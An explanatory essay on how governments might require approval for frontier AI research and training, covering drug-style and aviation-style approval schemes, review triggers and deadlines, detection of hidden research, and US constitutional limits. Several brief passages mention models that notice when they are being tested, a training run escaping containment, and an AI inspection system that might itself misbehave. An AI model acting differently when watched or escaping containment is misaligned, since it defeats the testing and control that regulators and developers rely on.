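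Some discoveries are dangerous because nobody can take them back. Mark and Scher (2025) recall in *Governing AI R&D* that physicists in the United States began withholding papers in 1940, before the government told them to. One withheld result showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured the same property, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The case shows that delaying publication can matter, but because the physicists had still done the research, it supports controlling what researchers publish at least as much as controlling what they study.

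The newest argument is that if each AI model speeds up work on the next, a dangerous model could contribute to several generations before an outsider sees any of them. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they do what they do. Amodei's waiting period would give people time to examine a model before it helped build the next one.

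A developer could impose such a wait on itself, and Anthropic says it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. But Schiff argues that competition makes voluntary restraint hard to sustain, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Suppose two developers each value the safety gained from a six-week wait at 1. A developer that waited alone would lose business worth 2, but if both waited, each would lose only 0.5. Neither will wait alone, because it would end up 1 worse off. A law that made both wait would leave each 0.5 better off. The law would help less if a third developer, in a country without the rule, took the business instead.

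### Why drug-style approval fits AI poorly

Carpenter and Ezell report that libertarian writers opposed an "FDA for AI" as soon as the idea became popular, arguing that self-regulation, duties of care and lawsuits could control the harm. Carpenter and Ezell reply that many industries have both those remedies and approval rules. Their own doubts are about whether approval would work. They define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto based on the results, and identify several conditions that make it workable for drugs.

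| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear thing to approve | A particular molecule | A model that further training or new software can change |
| Known companies | Firms with staff who deal with the regulator | A few large developers, and many others who modify models |
| Measurable risks | Familiar harms, such as liver damage, counted in large trials | Few agreed measures, and harms nobody has seen before |
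| Visible testing | Trials registered with the regulator and run in clinics | Private tests inside the company |
| Visible development | Hard to sell a medicine without doctors and insurers noticing | Large training runs need data centres, but smaller projects are easy to hide |

Carpenter and Ezell count enforcement and the lack of good measures of catastrophic risk among the greatest obstacles. Testers look for dangers they can already imagine. Before the 2008 crisis, for example, US regulators ran stress tests on housing finance companies but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices. The problem is worse at the planning stage because there is no model to test. But Carpenter and Ezell warn that regulators shouldn't refuse everything for which someone can imagine a terrible outcome, because people would also respond to the danger.

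Carpenter and Ezell don't think approval is impossible. The high price of training frontier models keeps the number of companies small, and the computing power involved is hard to hide. Approval might suit large training runs, some later modifications, or the operation of the data centres where developers train and store these models. They expect any workable system to grow out of lighter rules, as drug regulation did. The federal drug law of 1906 let officials remove products from sale, but they couldn't veto most new drugs until the 1938 law.

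Frontier AI has moved closer to some of these conditions since Carpenter and Ezell wrote. Developers now have safety frameworks and staff who deal with regulators, and outside reviewers have examined some internal systems. The measurement problem has not eased in the same way, because newer models more often consider whether they are being tested. Carpenter and Ezell also accept the objection to their gradual approach that society might not be able to recover and learn from the worst accidents.

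Delay is a more familiar objection, and the record of US chemical reviews partly supports it. Every developer, including those with safe projects, would have to wait for an understaffed agency. A rule could limit delays by covering few projects and setting firm deadlines, but an AI regulator could miss its deadlines, as the US chemical regulator does.

An approval rule could also protect the largest companies from competition. They can afford lawyers and compliance staff, and Carpenter and Ezell expect smaller organisations to find rigorous reporting harder. Exempting small developers would help. Anthropic's framework covers a company only if it trains very large models and has annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). But a new company would still face the full rule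 just as it became a serious rival. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval may even depend on an industry with few firms, which would give the regulator a reason to prefer concentration.

Finally, research might move abroad. Carpenter and Ezell expect weaker rules to attract laboratories and data centres, and they think international agreement matters more for AI than for drugs because the harm can cross borders. Drug regulation is a partly reassuring precedent, because European countries moved from looser standards towards the stricter American ones. But that took decades, and drug companies had to meet American standards to sell in the United States. A research rule has less influence over a foreign developer, unless the country also makes access to its market depend on how the developer trained the model.

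### A scheme modelled on aircraft certification

In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) describes a possible approval system that would cover a model from the first plan until after its release. He bases most of it on how the US aviation regulator certifies new types of aircraft. The system would apply to any model whose planned training would use more than a high threshold of computing.

1. Before training, the developer applies for a training authorisation. It describes the model, gives a timetable, predicts how the model's abilities will develop and shows that agreed safety and security measures are in place.
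2. The regulator monitors the training. Meanwhile it writes a list of requirements for legal release, and the developer plans an experiment to test each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments, and the regulator checks the results against the list.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues conditions for its release and for safety measures afterwards.

The first step is research approval and the last two are release approval. Splitting the decision this way suits the evidence, because at the planning stage the regulator can ask whether the developer's containment is good enough for the abilities the developer predicts. It doesn't have to decide then whether the finished model will be safe.

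The regulator can also check the predictions during the run. Suppose a developer predicts that its model will succeed at 20% of a set of hacking tasks halfway through training, and has containment suitable for a model that succeeds at 40%. If the model succeeds at 60% by that point, the regulator has a reason to pause the run even if nothing has gone wrong. Salvador recommends checking abilities at intermediate points partly to learn how predictable training is. A developer whose predictions repeatedly fail would then find it harder to get its next authorisation.

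Writing the requirements before the final tests makes it harder for either side to change the standard later, and the economic models suggest that this kind of commitment is valuable. A developer that plans the experiments could still choose ones its model will probably pass, so the regulator would need the power to reject a weak experiment and add its own.

Salvador recognises that the scheme depends on a complete list of requirements that would show a model is ready for release, and a reliable experiment for each one, neither of which exists yet. A computing threshold may catch safe models, and a company could use a model internally without permission. He therefore urges governments and developers to improve testing, start writing the requirements and get better at tracking computing power before they adopt the scheme.

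### Triggers, deadlines and secrets

Computing power is the simplest trigger for a review because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before it starts. This trigger works better for training runs than for the research behind them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using fewer than eight advanced chips or their equivalent. That is around 10²¹ operations, a hundred-thousandth of California's threshold of 10²⁶. A threshold low enough to catch such experiments would be impractical. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers usually need a lot of computing power to find out which are valuable.

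A law could instead cover everything that certain companies do. This would include small experiments at the places most able to use them, but also a lot of harmless work. If a company ran 1,000 experiments a month and each review took one official a day, the regulator would need about 50 officials for that company alone. The law could reduce this load by requiring approval only for certain types of experiment, such as training with live internet access or letting a model run AI research with little supervision. Pathogen rules use such categories, and their vague wording shows how hard the categories are to define. The most workable arrangement is probably to license the company and require separate approval only for very large runs and a short list of dangerous experiments.

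For those projects, the developer could submit the predictions and security measures in Salvador's scheme, along with the results of a test in which outsiders try to breach its containment. Scher also suggests that companies register research plans in advance and that several employees from different divisions sign statements about what the company is doing. Requiring several signatures makes it harder for one manager to hide a project, though employees who sign in good faith can still be wrong.

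The 1938 drug law gave the FDA 60 days to reject a drug, and Congress raised this to 180 days in 1962. For AI, a 60-day review might take up a large part of the time that a model is its developer's best. Evaluators who already work inside the company could avoid much of that delay by starting before the formal application arrives.

The law must also specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. Automatic permission rewards developers for sending a long, confusing application at the last moment, while automatic refusal lets a slow or understaffed agency block research without giving a reason. The better rule is whichever decision the regulator would make without test results. In the first example, it would refuse an untested run if a dangerous run would cause society a loss of 9, but permit it if the loss were only 3. Automatic permission therefore makes sense for moderate risks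 and automatic refusal for severe ones. With automatic refusal, the law could let the developer ask a court to order a decision, so that the agency can't delay forever.

The regulator first has to write its rules, which can take longer than reviewing a project. Mark and Scher describe the usual US process for an important rule. The White House budget office may take up to 90 days to review the proposal, the public then gets 30 to 180 days to comment, and a final review may take another 90. These stages take up to 360 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. New reporting forms need separate approval, and the steps Mark and Scher list for that add up to 268 days, although they give the total as 208.

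They want Congress to exempt AI rules from most of this. Agencies can already skip public comment for "good cause", and a 2012 government survey found that agencies issued about a third of rules without advance notice. Courts sometimes reject that justification, as one did when it struck down a federal mask mandate during the pandemic. Skipping comments would also deprive the regulator of criticism from independent researchers, which it needs more than most agencies do. Congress could let the agency update technical thresholds quickly but require a comment period soon afterwards.

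Developers will resist giving their plans to a regulator that might leak them. Salvador recommends strict security for information and staff. Having inspectors read sensitive material at the company's offices would reduce the number of copies. This has a precedent in nuclear regulation, where, Scher notes, the US regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every power plant since 1978. He also suggests having an AI system read a company's code and report only possible violations, so that no inspector sees the rest. But the company might deceive the system, and the system itself might misbehave. US law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets from the documents they release to the public.

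### Finding research that nobody reported

An approval rule gives a developer a new reason to hide its work. Scher examines how governments could detect hidden research under an international ban on work towards superintelligence, which would be much harder to enforce than a national permit system. He lists 28 measures, from interviewing researchers to monitoring AI chips, and says some are not ready for use.

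Large, law-abiding companies are easier to monitor because the government knows about them, they keep records, and hundreds of people may know about a major project. A regulator could post inspectors there, compare the company's use of computing power with its approved plans, and investigate if a model showed abilities that those plans didn't explain. Secret government projects and small independent groups are harder to find. Scher knows of no method that could reliably locate every group of computers big enough for a small but important experiment. He estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, a small enough number to make it easier to know whom to ask. That advantage will shrink as AI systems take over more of the research.

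Employees are likely to be the best source of information about hidden work. The US securities regulator pays people who report violations between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects, and it has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The same formula would give employees little incentive to report under California's AI law, where the maximum penalty of $1 million would produce a reward of at most $300,000. An employee might lose far more than that by ending a career at a frontier developer. Larger penalties would therefore help regulators detect violations as well as deter them.

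The regulator would need many more staff than any AI agency has now. Carpenter and Ezell note that US government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners. The regulator should also require the most important tests before approval, because drug companies have been slow to finish promised studies once their drugs are approved. Companies promised 85 studies of drugs approved in 2008, but five years later they had completed only 26 and submitted another eight for review.

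### What the US Constitution allows

Congress would probably have to pass a new law before any agency could require approval for research. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' own readings of the law. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has general power to control frontier AI. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to demand reports from developers, exists mainly to secure supplies for national defence. The export controls of June 2026 did halt two models, but Anthropic never challenged them in court.

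A new law would also have to respect the constitutional right to free speech. Courts are suspicious of prior restraints, which are government actions that stop speech before it happens. Whether this limits AI rules depends on what counts as speech. In the 1990s a researcher, Bernstein, challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program, and the courts treated the program as protected because people used it to exchange ideas. Mark and Scher infer that the Constitution probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. The Supreme Court has never decided the question.

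Even if courts treated a model as speech, a licensing rule could survive. Mark and Scher say it would need clear standards, prompt decisions, the chance to appeal to a court, and a duty on the government to justify a refusal. The secret criteria of the 2026 government reviews would be hard to defend under these requirements. The duty to justify a refusal could also conflict with a strict approval standard. A regulator with a 90% standard refuses untested projects because nobody has shown they are safe, but a judge might want evidence that they are dangerous. The rule would not need these safeguards if the court saw it as controlling what software does rather than what it expresses, and courts have often taken that view of rules on software.

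A ban on sharing research results would face a much harder test. The government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, the standard it failed to meet in 1971 when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. It won once, in 1979, when a federal judge stopped The Progressive magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

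The government's argument in that case relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which dates from 1946. Under the Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. A 1954 revision let private companies see some of this information so they could build power stations. Mark and Scher consider the Act the best precedent for making some AI research secret. But a bomb requires rare materials, which limits what anyone can do with a leaked idea, while a new training method may need only computers. They also wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet shown its destructive power as the bomb had. The break-ins of 2026 are evidence of real harm, but that harm is still far from what a judge would call irreparable.

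Research approval need not involve a ban on publication. Mark and Scher treat permission to train a model as a kind of licensing, which courts judge less strictly than censorship. The difference is even clearer when a developer keeps its research secret, because it then has little basis for claiming that the government has stopped it from publishing. The legal risk would grow if the rule covered university researchers or stopped scientists from discussing their ideas.

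A developer also has a right to fair treatment before the government takes away something the developer is entitled to. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend a driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver might be at fault. An AI company with a permanent licence could make a similar claim. Mark and Scher therefore recommend that licences expire unless renewed, and that the law define exactly when a developer becomes entitled to continue. A company that has only applied to start a training run has a weaker claim than one halfway through an approved run.

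In an emergency the government can act first and hold the hearing later, as courts have allowed when officials seize spoiled food. A regulator could probably use this power to stop a run that was escaping its containment. It would have more trouble defending a long halt without a hearing, and Mark and Scher leave open whether it would owe the developer compensation for the money already spent on the model.
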